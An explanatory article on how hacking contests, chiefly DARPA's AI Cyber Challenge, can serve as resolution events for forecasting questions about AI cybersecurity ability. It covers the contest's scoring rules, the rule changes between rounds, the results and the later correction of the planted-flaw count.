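# Hacking contests as resolution events for forecasts about AI and cybersecurity

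## Why forecasters tie questions to hacking contests, and the terms involved

In a hacking contest, teams break into computer systems, or find flaws that would let someone break in, under rules and scoring that the organisers set. The best-known series dates from 1996, and most contests serve as training and sport. They also interest people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence, because each one has a date, a scoreboard and a named winner that they can check predictions against. The contests best suited to this are the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA; Pwn2Own; the capture-the-flag final at the DEF CON hacker convention; and various events at which AI systems compete against people or alongside them. How much forecasters can learn about AI from a result depends on how the organisers designed the contest and how the forecasters worded the question.

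### Questions, criteria and annulment

A forecasting question asks about a future event whose outcome someone can later check, typically in the form "Will X happen by date Y?" Forecasters answer with a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combines their answers into a community prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. "Resolving" a question means deciding its outcome. The resolution criterion is the written condition that determines whether the answer is yes or no, and the resolution source is the page or organization the platform relies on to check that condition. For "Will it rain in Oslo on 1 June?", the criterion might be at least one millimetre of rain at a particular weather station, and the source might be the weather service's published table.

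Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

Annulment means closing a question without a yes or no answer, because neither would be fair, and not counting any forecasts on it. Under its rules, Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but "a key assumption of the question was overturned". If nobody can establish what happened, it labels the question Ambiguous instead, and those forecasts aren't scored either. Many of the assumptions that fail are unwritten, such as that an organisation will keep publishing its figures or keep calculating them the same way. A contest question usually assumes that the contest will take place, that its rules will stay roughly the same,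 and that the organisers will publish a full result.

### Why "as well as experts" needs something firmer

People mostly want to forecast claims like "AI can hack as well as experts by the end of 2027". Such a claim fails a test that Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* borrow from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. To pass, a question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitely whether it came true. Here the clairvoyant would have to ask which AI is meant, how much human help it gets and how large its budget is. They would also have to ask whether "experts" means working security testers or the few dozen best exploit writers in the world, and whether "hack" means websites, phones or a company's whole network. The target matters because an AI could be better than the experts at hacking websites while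 still being worse at hacking phones.

Forecasting questions about AI hacking often rely on expert opinion. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the market *Stephen Casper* (2026) is about whether a system with hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos, an Anthropic model, will be widely available by the end of 2026. It resolves yes if "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus" recognise one. Those three are joined by an "or", and they could easily disagree. Other questions are about damage. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved no, as nearly everyone had expected, but the threshold was so high that this result is compatible with almost any level of AI hacking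 skill short of catastrophe. Official statistics are a poor alternative. A Lawfare article about a cybersecurity forecasting tournament that ended in June 2023 criticised the lack of consistent, high-level public data in the field.

A hacking contest seems well suited to forecasting questions. Metaculus' guidelines use a scheduled contest as their example of an outcome that arrives at a known time, so that forecasting can stop just before it. The organisers publish the scoreboard, which helps because Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Human experts also compete, so AI systems can be compared with them.

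Question writers already use contests this way in other fields. Metaculus' *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* drew 485 forecasters, who put the chance at 0.8%, and it resolved no. Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* concerns forecasting tournaments before 2030 and has stood at 98%. The reasons listed for that high figure include that a single AI victory suffices and that more tournaments mean more chances. The same effect applies to hacking contests. If an AI system has a 10% chance of winning any one event, and the events are independent, its chance of winning at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if the system doesn't improve.

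### The security terms

A small program on a server might ask for the user's name, set aside room for 64 characters, and then copy in whatever the user typed without checking the length.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something it should not. Here the flaw is the missing length check, which lets a name that is too long spill into neighbouring memory (a "buffer overflow"). The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has well over a dozen definitions of the term, ranging from a weakness that an attacker could exploit to "the inability to withstand adversity".

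An *exploit* is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause a forbidden effect. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* notes define it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. In the example, the exploit would be a name crafted so that the overflowing part takes control of the program. Finding the missing check may take minutes and writing the exploit weeks, and some flaws never allow more than a crash. "AI found a vulnerability" and "AI wrote an exploit" are therefore different events, and question writers have to specify which one counts.

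A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw, in this case one line that rejects long names. NIST's *Update* entry covers patches and other modifications that correct security or functionality problems. Deleting the name prompt would also stop the attack, but it would break the program, so anyone who scores patches has to test that the software still works.

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones that break it. A fuzzer would send the server thousands of random names and soon hit one that crashes it. The *Fuzzing* entry from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, explains that testers can easily try many inputs because they don't need to know the correct output, but errors that cause no visible trouble are harder to catch. Because fuzzing needs no language model, a flaw "found automatically" is weak evidence about AI until someone explains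 which part of the system found it.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it, but definitions differ. NIST's *zero day attack* entry refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* counts any vulnerability without a public fix, and traces the name to the number of days the vendor has known about it. A flaw that the vendor has known about for three months without releasing a fix is a zero-day by RAND's definition and arguably not by NIST's. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat researchers (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts only flaws that attackers exploited in the wild, and reports 90 for 2025. That count excludes a new flaw demonstrated by a contestant if the vendor fixes it before any attacker uses it.

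The last term is *flag*, a short string such as `flag{n4me_t00_long}` that the contest's organisers hide on the server, where only someone who has taken over the program can read it. Contestants hand in the string to prove they broke in.

### Two kinds of capture the flag

In a capture the flag (CTF) contest, teams break into prepared targets and submit flags for points. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined 22 notable events closely and ran statistics on 879. The usual format was "Jeopardy", a board of separate puzzles like the one on the American quiz show. A board might offer 300 points for the name program, 100 for a badly encrypted message and 200 for a recording of network traffic with something hidden in it. A team that solves the first two has 400. Teams cannot interfere with one another. Software checks the flags,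 so the contest doesn't need judges.

Points are less reliable, because many organisers set a puzzle's final value by how many teams solved it, with rarely solved puzzles worth more. If AI tools let fifty teams solve a type of puzzle that only five solved the year before, that puzzle is worth fewer points, and a team's total can fall even if the team has improved.

In an attack-defence CTF, teams attack each other's running services while keeping their own working. CTFtime, a website that covers these contests, describes this as the first CTF format. Teams usually get some time to patch their services and prepare exploits before the organisers connect the networks. Suppose three teams each run a copy of the name program, and the organisers place a fresh flag in every copy every five minutes. Red has an exploit ready and collects a flag from Blue and from Green each round. Blue patches its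 copy after twenty minutes and loses no more flags. Green switches its copy off and loses the points for keeping it available. Red's total depends on both its own skill and how slowly the other two reacted, so the same performance against better opponents would have scored less.

Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider attack-defence a practical model of real security work and Jeopardy "less representative of realistic security skillsets". They add that well-chosen puzzles largely make up for this. They also describe a variant, the exploit contest, in which entrants attack real software and look for unreported flaws. This format is the closest of the three to what an actual attacker does.

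### Two ways for a question to fail

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones. His example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. His example of a misaligned question is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

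A question about whether an AI will win a contest can be hard to resolve if it doesn't define what counts as an AI winning. For example, an invented question might ask "Will an AI win the 2027 Northgate CTF?" about an equally fictional event. If four students win with software agents that solved 38 of the 40 puzzles, readers could reasonably disagree about the answer. The question needed to distinguish an AI team, where AI agents solve the puzzles and people only set up or supervise, from an AI-assisted team, where people compete using AI tools. A Manifold market on whether machine-learning models will win the MIT Mystery Hunt, an annual puzzle race, suggests how much detail this distinction requires. Its rules let people carry out physical tasks for the model but not solve an ordinary web puzzle themselves, and they leave other cases to "best judgement". The market's author also promises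 to enter a team if the models get close, so the person who wrote the question could influence its outcome.

A tidier question would be "Will any AI team solve at least 90% of the puzzles at the 2027 Northgate CTF, according to the official scoreboard?" Anyone can check the answer in five minutes, but it may be a poor measure of AI progress because the organisers choose the difficulty. A two-year-old model could reach 90% if the puzzles are easy, and the question could resolve no in a year of rapid progress if the organisers write harder puzzles because of AI. The score may also depend on how much teams spend. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), OtterSec, a security company that sponsors such events, complains that AI has made them "pay-to-win".

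The result is even weaker evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Every puzzle contains a flaw planted to be found and a flag that confirms success, while a criminal probing a bank has neither. Some question writers exclude contests, apparently for this reason. Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* counts only flaws in real deployed systems that receive a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and explicitly excludes CTFs.

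Fixing one of these problems can cause the other. Gil points out that tight wording leaves an arbiter no room to follow a question's intent when the literal criteria give the wrong result. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a modest safeguard, which is to check whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do. The headline "Will AI match top hackers?" would fail this check if the criterion were about the Northgate scoreboard.

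### Four properties to check in any contest

How far a contest is open to these failures depends mostly on four things.

Forecasters tie questions to hacking contests partly because the organisers control the scoring. Organisers who planted the flaws themselves know how many there are, so they can work out what share an entrant found. In ordinary software, nobody knows the total. Scores can also depend on small rules, such as how many attempts are allowed. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, about a hacking benchmark, let an AI system have up to ten attempts at a task because human CTF teams can generally submit more than once. Its writers called that limit a judgement call.

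Whether entrants know the targets in advance changes what a win measures. With months of notice, they may do most of the work at home, so a five-minute success on the day doesn't show how long the work took or how much of it was done by people rather than AI. Surprise targets test speed under pressure. Advance notice makes a contest a worse measure of speed but not necessarily less realistic, since real attackers often pick a target and take their time.

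A contest may also not be held again. When a resolution source disappears, Metaculus tries by default to substitute a functional equivalent. That works well enough for a rainfall table, but it is much less clear what would be equivalent to a cancelled contest, or to one that returns under the same name with different rules. Some question writers plan for this. Under the rules of a Manifold market on the ARC Grand Prize, a $1 million award for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, if the test or the pass mark changes, the market resolves based on whether the prize of that name is paid.

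The last property is who may enter. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found in 2021 that entry restrictions were usually only about location. Organisers can now also restrict AI entrants, and they can change that rule between editions. A question about AI success in a contest will resolve to no if the contest bars AI teams or the strongest developers don't enter, however good the models are.

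## How DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted bugs and scored the finalists

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is probably the closest of the hacking contests to a controlled experiment. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted bugs in software and then tested the systems on it.

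The fullest account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who had the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code. They include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which won, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so they have first-hand knowledge of the contest and some stake in how it looks. They count 42 teams in the semifinal of August 2024. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company that reached the final, counted 39, and DARPA (2024) reported receiving "nearly 40" systems. Perhaps a few registered teams did not submit a system. A question on whether at least 40 teams would compete could have resolved either way, depending on the source used.

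Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final, where the top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. In spring 2025, three unscored exhibition rounds let the teams and the organisers find faults in their own equipment. The scored round opened on 26 June and lasted about 143 hours. Each system could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of calls to commercial language models across 53 tasks.

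DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON in August, about five weeks after the systems had stopped. In the meantime, it gave each team the logs of its own system on condition that the team kept them private. A forecasting question about the result should have closed on 26 June, because one that stayed open until DEF CON would have been about a finished event, and some forecasters could have known part of the answer.

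### Planted bugs in real projects

Every task started from a real open-source project written in C or Java. The organisers drew on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and worked with its staff to add important projects that it did not yet cover. OSS-Fuzz supplied a standard way to build each project, along with *harnesses*, small programs that each pass input to one part of the project, such as the function that reads an image file. A system had to find input that crashed the project when passed through a harness.

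The 24 projects ranged in size from libexif, an image library with about 16,000 lines, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. Some had a single harness and one had 55.

The organisers wrote synthetic vulnerabilities into this code. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were handmade and modelled on publicly known flaws. The organisers wrote new flaws instead of reusing old ones because a language model may have read about a published flaw and its fix during training, and a system could then score by recalling the flaw rather than searching for it. A few of the 63 were real zero-days that the organisers had found while preparing the tasks or had taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

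Planting bugs creates a different shortcut, because teams can look for traces of the organisers' work. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) forbids teams to compare the task code with the public version, detect the organisers' coding style, or build a model that works as a lookup table of known flaws. Even so, some traces remained. At least three of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with a "flag" string, as in a capture-the-flag contest, and a correct patch only had to delete the backdoor.

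The tasks came in two forms:

- In a *full-scan* task, the system received a whole codebase and had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in it. There were 16 of these.
- In a *delta-scan* task, it received a codebase and a proposed change, and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. There were 32. DARPA's example of an exposed flaw is a settings change that switches on old, vulnerable code which nobody could reach before.

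Some tasks had no planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues count eight in the text, but their task-by-task table shows twelve. These tasks gave the systems a chance to find real zero-days, which earned the same points as planted flaws. Among the delta-scan tasks, the changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, and those without one were at least about 3,200 lines long. A system could in principle have told them apart by size alone, though there is no sign that any did.

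The remaining five of the 53 tasks had no harnesses, and nothing in them counted towards the score.

The organisers also decided how hard the flaws would be. In Wireshark and in shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, they planted mostly flaws that ordinary fuzzing can find, because they wanted those tasks to test how well the systems patched flaws and sorted duplicates. The percentage of planted flaws that the systems found depends partly on choices like this one.

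### What earned points

Systems could earn points in four ways. They could submit a *proof of vulnerability*, which is an input that reproducibly crashes the project, or a *patch* that stopped the crash while the project's own tests still passed. During the round, the organisers sent out 13 bug reports styled like an automatic code scanner's, and the systems had to *judge* whether each was true. Eight were true and five were false. Systems could also submit a *bundle*, a statement that a certain proof, patch and report all concerned the same flaw.

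| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline | When it counts as inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 | The crash does not reproduce |
| Patch | 6 | 3 | It does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or duplicates the team's other patches |
| Judgement of a report | 1 | 0.5 | It is wrong, or the team replaces it later |
| Bundle of a proof and a patch | 4 | 2 | A pairing is wrong, or the bundle is a duplicate |

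The first three lose value in a straight line as time passes. DARPA multiplied the full points by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

which is 1 at the start and 0.5 at the deadline. For a report, the clock starts when the organisers send it out. If a system submits several proofs of the same flaw, only the last one scores, at its later and lower value.

A correct bundle is worth

0.5 × (points for the proof + points for the patch) + b.

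The bonus b is 0 if the bundle includes no report, 1 if it correctly ties a report to a proof, 2 if it ties one to a patch, and 3 if it ties all three together, so a bundle can earn at most 7 points. If a pairing is wrong, the system gets no bonus and the rest of the bundle's value is subtracted from its score. DARPA reasoned that a correct bundle saves a developer time and a wrong one wastes it.

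The last step is the accuracy multiplier. For each task, let r be the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. The task score is the sum of all the points above, multiplied by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

At 90% accuracy the multiplier is 0.9999, at 50% it is 0.9375 and at 40% it is 0.87. This rule is lenient, since a system that made five bad submissions for every good one would still have kept 52% of its points. Some failures did not count, including duplicate proofs that crash the program and patches that build but fail the project's tests. DARPA excused those patches because developers routinely submit a fix, see it fail an automated test and try again. A team's final score was the sum of its task scores.

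After each deadline, the organisers also tested patches against crashing inputs. They pooled the inputs from all seven systems, added their own, and grouped them by the flaw each one triggered. A patch earned points only if it stopped every input in a group, so an input found by one team could prevent another team's patch from scoring.

This was a good test of patches. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that it rewarded fixing the cause of a flaw over filtering out one particular input. But it also let teams hurt their rivals. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's proofs could get past other teams' patches and lower their accuracy. Rivals could also help, because a system could patch a flaw it had never triggered, and the patch scored only if another team or the organisers had proved that flaw. A team's total therefore depended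 partly on who else was playing, as in an attack-defence CTF.

### One task, scored

Take a six-hour delta-scan task in which a system finds one flaw and receives no bug report.

It submits a proof after one hour. Five of the six hours remain, so the time factor is 0.5 + 5/12 = 0.917, and the proof earns 2 × 0.917 = 1.83 points.

It submits a patch after three hours. The time factor is now 0.5 + 3/12 = 0.75, so the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.

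It then bundles the two. A correct bundle adds half the sum of their scores, (1.83 + 4.5) / 2 = 3.17. All three submissions are accurate, so the multiplier is 1 and the task score is 1.83 + 4.5 + 3.17 = 9.5.

If the patch fixes a real flaw other than the one the proof triggers, both still earn their points, but the bundle subtracts 3.17, which leaves 3.17. The wrong bundle also makes one of the three submissions inaccurate, so the score is multiplied by 0.988, for a final score of 3.13.

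Submitting proofs that do not reproduce lowers the score much less. If the system gets everything right but also submits three such proofs, its accuracy is 50% and its score is 9.5 × 0.9375 = 8.91. It loses about 0.6 of a point, compared with more than six for one wrong link.

A rival team can also greatly reduce a system's score. If the system does exactly the same work as in the first case, but another team finds a second input that triggers the same flaw despite the patch, the system loses the 4.5 points for the patch. On a literal reading of DARPA's rules, the bundle is still correct because the patch stops the crash the system paired it with, but the bundle now adds only half of 1.83. The task score falls from 9.5 to 2.72.

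### What a question writer gets from this

The question "Will the finalists together patch at least half of the planted vulnerabilities?" has a definite answer because the organisers planted the flaws. Without the word "planted", the question would have no settled denominator, because DARPA did not fix the full list of scorable vulnerabilities in advance. It worked out that list afterwards from the flaws that the systems and the organisers had proved.

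There is little doubt that the AI systems did the solving in this contest, because the organisers cut off each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened. The systems could reach little beyond the contest's servers, approved language models and whatever they needed to build the projects. Humans had, however, spent up to two years designing the systems. In an ordinary CTF, doubt about who did the solving would make an "AI wins" question hard to resolve.

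The contest enforced autonomy but not the use of language models. Two of the seven finalists, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing to produce their proofs and gave language models a supporting role. Anyone writing a question about what "AI" found in the contest should therefore specify whether any finding by a cyber reasoning system counts.

Equal budgets rule out one common explanation for a result, that the winner had more money to spend during the round. DARPA ignored anything a system submitted after it had exhausted either budget. Teams used between 8% and 87% of their cloud budgets. The caps applied only to the round, so they did not equalise the teams' staff or experience.

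The results are also unusually easy to check. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the finalists' systems, the tasks and the software that computed the final scores, so a forecaster who doubts the results can rerun the calculation.

These controls make the scores precise, but the scores measure only what DARPA chose to reward. DARPA wanted tools that help the maintainers of open-source software, so it gave a patch three times the weight of a proof. A system that instantly proved ten flaws and patched none would score 20, while one that instantly proved, patched and bundled two would score 24. The second system is the better tool for a maintainer, but the first should be more worrying to someone concerned about AI-assisted attacks, and a reader couldn't tell that from the ranking.

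The contest provides little evidence about AI's ability to attack software. DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets input crash the program through a harness. No system had to turn a crash into an exploit that takes control of anything. The systems also had the source code and ready-made entry points, while an attacker targeting a commercial product often has neither. The result also provides no direct evidence on whether AI hacks "as well as experts", because no human team attempted the same tasks.

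Most of the contest's design is acceptable for a forecasting question about defensive work on open-source code. "Will Team Atlanta win the AI Cyber Challenge?" is clear, fair and easy to resolve. The question becomes misleading if readers assume the winner is the best AI hacker, because the winner is the team that scored highest under a particular set of weights, deadlines and penalties.

### How the rules changed between rounds

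Comparing the semifinal and final results is a poor way to test whether the systems improved between rounds. The semifinal scoring, described in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), differs from the final's in nearly every part.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Five, with the Linux kernel and Jenkins named beforehand | 24, none named beforehand |
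| A valid proof | A crash, plus the code change that caused it and the type of error detector that would catch it | A reproducible crash |
| A valid patch | Only for a flaw the same system had proved | For any flaw that any team or the organisers had proved |
| Speed | Mattered only as the last tie-breaker | Up to half the points |
| Accuracy | Penalty based on the number of bad submissions in the whole round | Penalty based on the share of bad submissions in each task |
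| Reports and bundles | None | Both scored |
| Computing | Three identical machines, no internet | A cloud account that each team set up itself |
| Team's own language models | Banned | Allowed with approval |

DARPA also calculated the semifinal score differently. It took the logarithm of the points for discovery, so that each further find was worth less than the one before, and added the weighted points for patches. It then multiplied the result by the accuracy penalty and by a diversity multiplier of up to 2 for systems that handled many types of flaw. The final used neither the logarithm nor the diversity multiplier, so a team's scores in the two rounds can't be meaningfully compared.

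Counting flaws avoids the problem of units, but the semifinal and final still differed in other ways. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only after proving the flaw itself, so if it wrote good patches but was bad at triggering crashes, most of its skill went unscored. Zhang and colleagues list this among the lessons the organisers took from the semifinal, and the final's rules let the same system earn 6 points for each patch submitted without that proof. It would have patched more flaws in 2025 than in 2024 even if it had not improved. The language models also improved, the teams had another year, the tasks were new, and the number of systems searching fell from about 40 to seven. A rise in the share of flaws patched reflects all of these changes, and the published totals are not enough to separate their effects.

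The two rounds were still similar in some ways. Both used C and Java projects and required an input that crashed the program, and all seven finalists had competed in the semifinal. A large jump in the share of planted flaws that the systems found would therefore be some evidence of progress, but it would not be enough to estimate a growth rate.

DARPA also changed the rules during the final. Its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), published in March 2025, set the accuracy multiplier at 1 − (r − 1)², so a system with 50% accuracy kept 75% of its points. The revised guide of 6 June raised this to 93.75%, which would have increased the score for the task in the worked example from 7.13 to 8.91 at that accuracy. The revision also stopped counting duplicate proofs as inaccurate. It was published 20 days before the scored round and favoured teams that submitted freely. Anyone who forecast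 the ranking in April from the published formula would have used the wrong one, which mattered because accuracy penalties decided which team came second.

Earlier changes were more drastic. The original schedule had a qualifying competition followed by a semifinal, but in December 2023 DARPA merged them into one event (DARPA, 2023). A forecasting question about who would get through the qualifying competition would then have had no event to resolve it, and the platform would have had to annul the question or use the semifinal instead. The draft scoring rules that Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) reviewed a month later included a small bonus for tidily formatted patches, but DARPA had dropped the bonus by the spring.

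DARPA reserved the right to introduce new rules at any time, and to disqualify teams for breaking either the written rules or the spirit of the contest. A question writer could not have predicted the specific changes, but could have allowed for them. The question "Will Trail of Bits finish in the top three, according to DARPA's announcement?" meant much the same in June as it had in March, while the meaning of "Will the winner score more than 300 points?" had changed.

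## What the AI Cyber Challenge results measured, and the figures that later changed

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than second-place Trail of Bits. Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and received $1.5 million less in prize money.

The points in the table below come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), the slides that Andrew Carney, DARPA's manager for the contest, showed at DEF CON. The second-to-last column, from Zhang and colleagues, shows how much each team lost to the accuracy multiplier.

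| Team | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
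| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

### Why the scores were so far apart

The totals largely reflect which systems kept running for six days with nobody to restart them, so they are not simply a ranking of skill at finding and fixing flaws.

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Team Atlanta scored in every one. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits nearly stopped scoring after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Wireshark task in phase three was the cause. Its 47 harnesses compile to about 20.9 GB each, roughly a terabyte in all, so a system that didn't manage its disk space could fill the disk and crash. This is only their hypothesis, because the teams sent the organisers only part of their logs. Lacrosse's failure is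 better documented. The machine that handed out its work ran out of memory, and after that the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Taesoo Kim recalls that the winner, Team Atlanta, found a serious fault in its own system six hours before the submission deadline. During the round, the system still failed without warning on every task built from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

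In the table, 42-b3yond-6ug has the second-highest score for proofs but almost no points for patches. The team concluded that it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how its system submitted patches. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of the team, explains that it wrote its patch submitter after DARPA announced the final rules on duplicates, so close to the deadline that testing was "a nightmare". The bug was probably in that component. By a rough calculation, if the team had earned patch points in the same proportion to its proof points as Trail of Bits did, it would have had about 136 of them and a total near 226, enough for second place.

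It also weakens an inference that forecasters might draw from the ranking. Teams that spent more on language models generally finished higher, from $29,400 for Team Atlanta down to about $600 for Lacrosse. But 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models, was second at proving flaws. Shellphish spent $2,900 of its $50,000 allowance and reported that it had misconfigured its model budget. A question such as "Will a system built mainly around fuzzing finish in the top three?" would have resolved no, possibly because of a submission bug.

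Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of accuracy penalties. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Only 61.8% of Theori's proofs and 31.7% of its patches counted as accurate, and most of the inaccurate submissions came in bursts on a few tasks. Theori's penalty was 16.3 points, and it would have kept second place with a penalty below 7.6. Trail of Bits (2025) had guessed soon after the awards, before it had the data, that accuracy decided second place.

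Two teams that reported finding the same number of vulnerabilities finished 66 points apart. Trail of Bits reports that it found 28, and FuzzingBrain, the project site of the fourth-placed team, also claims 28, six of them zero-days. Carney said on the podcast that the scoreboard accurately reflected how the teams performed in the competition, but not their capability.

### From 70 planted bugs to 63

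Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Those two counts have stayed the same since the awards, but the number of flaws DARPA says it planted has changed.

On 8 August 2025 Carney gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which meant the systems had found 77% of them and patched 61%. DARPA's website had the same total. A PythiaCyber blog post from that month, *AI Does Well At Detecting And Defeating Malicious Code...Doesn't It?* (2025), quotes the page as reporting 54 flaws found in "70 challenges". DARPA's page, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), now gives 63 planted flaws, with 86% found and 68% patched. DARPA explains in an editor's note that the competition's administrator settled on 63 "upon further review". The contest's co-sponsor also uses 63 in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

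DARPA did not date the note. The best clue is the podcast DARPA released on 22 September 2025. The host still gives the figure as 70, and he mentions that all seven teams had published their systems. The last two releases were due on 24 August, so he probably recorded that passage in late August at the earliest. The correction therefore seems to have come at least several weeks after the awards, and perhaps after 22 September, although the podcast could easily have kept the old figure after the web page was corrected.

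DARPA also did not explain which seven flaws it had dropped. They may have been in the five unscored tasks, since Carney's slide showed the 70 flaws beside 53 tasks, a number that includes those five, but this is a guess. Either way, 63 is the better number for judging the systems, because Zhang and colleagues list each of the 63 flaws.

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked, "Will the finalists find at least 80% of the planted vulnerabilities, according to DARPA's website?" Someone resolving it on 9 August 2025 would have divided 54 by 70, got 77.1% and answered no. Someone using the same page today would divide 54 by 63, get 85.7% and answer yes, although the systems did nothing in between. The answer would change in the same way for any threshold from just above 77.1% up to 85.7%. For patches, the range is 61.4% to 68.3%, which includes two-thirds, a threshold a question writer might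 well choose. A question about the count, such as "at least 50 planted flaws", would have avoided this problem. So would one that fixed the date for reading the page, or that counted corrections only up to a stated day.

A second problem with DARPA's text is that it describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified", up from 25% at the semifinal. The 43 patches are 68% of the flaws DARPA planted, but 80% of those the systems identified.

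| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 | 43 | 43 |
| Patched, as a share of planted flaws | 25% | 61% | 68% |
| Patched, as a share of found flaws | 68% | 80% | 80% |

By coincidence, 68% is also the correct semifinal figure for the share of found flaws that the teams patched. On that measure, which is the one DARPA's sentence describes, the teams went from 68% to 80%, a much smaller rise than from 25% to 68%. The 80% is rounded up from 79.6%, so a question asking whether the systems would patch at least 80% of the flaws they found would resolve no on the raw counts but could easily resolve yes on a rounded percentage.

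Some news reports added new errors. Axios repeated DARPA's first figures correctly, but Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) stated that the teams had "uncovered 70 synthetic vulnerabilities", which was the number planted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported that 59% were found and 43% patched. Both numbers appear on Carney's slides as counts, so the reporter may have taken them for percentages. The slides give 59 as the number of flaws planted for the semifinal and 43 as the number patched in the final. All three versions would have met a criterion that accepts "credible media reports".

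The contest's best-known cost figure, $152, is also easy to misread. On Carney's slide it is the cost per success, where a success is any proof, patch, report judgement or bundle that scored. The magazine reported it as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is about fifty times the quoted figure, though it overstates what a single system needs, since several teams often did the same work.

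### What simpler tools could find and fix

A result of 86% means little unless we know how an ordinary tool would have done on the same flaws. DARPA didn't enter a baseline system, so Zhang and colleagues ran baseline systems afterwards.

They searched for flaws with plain parallel fuzzing and no language model. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated the run three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Triggering a Java flaw more often requires carefully structured input, such as a valid XML file. Many of the planted Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

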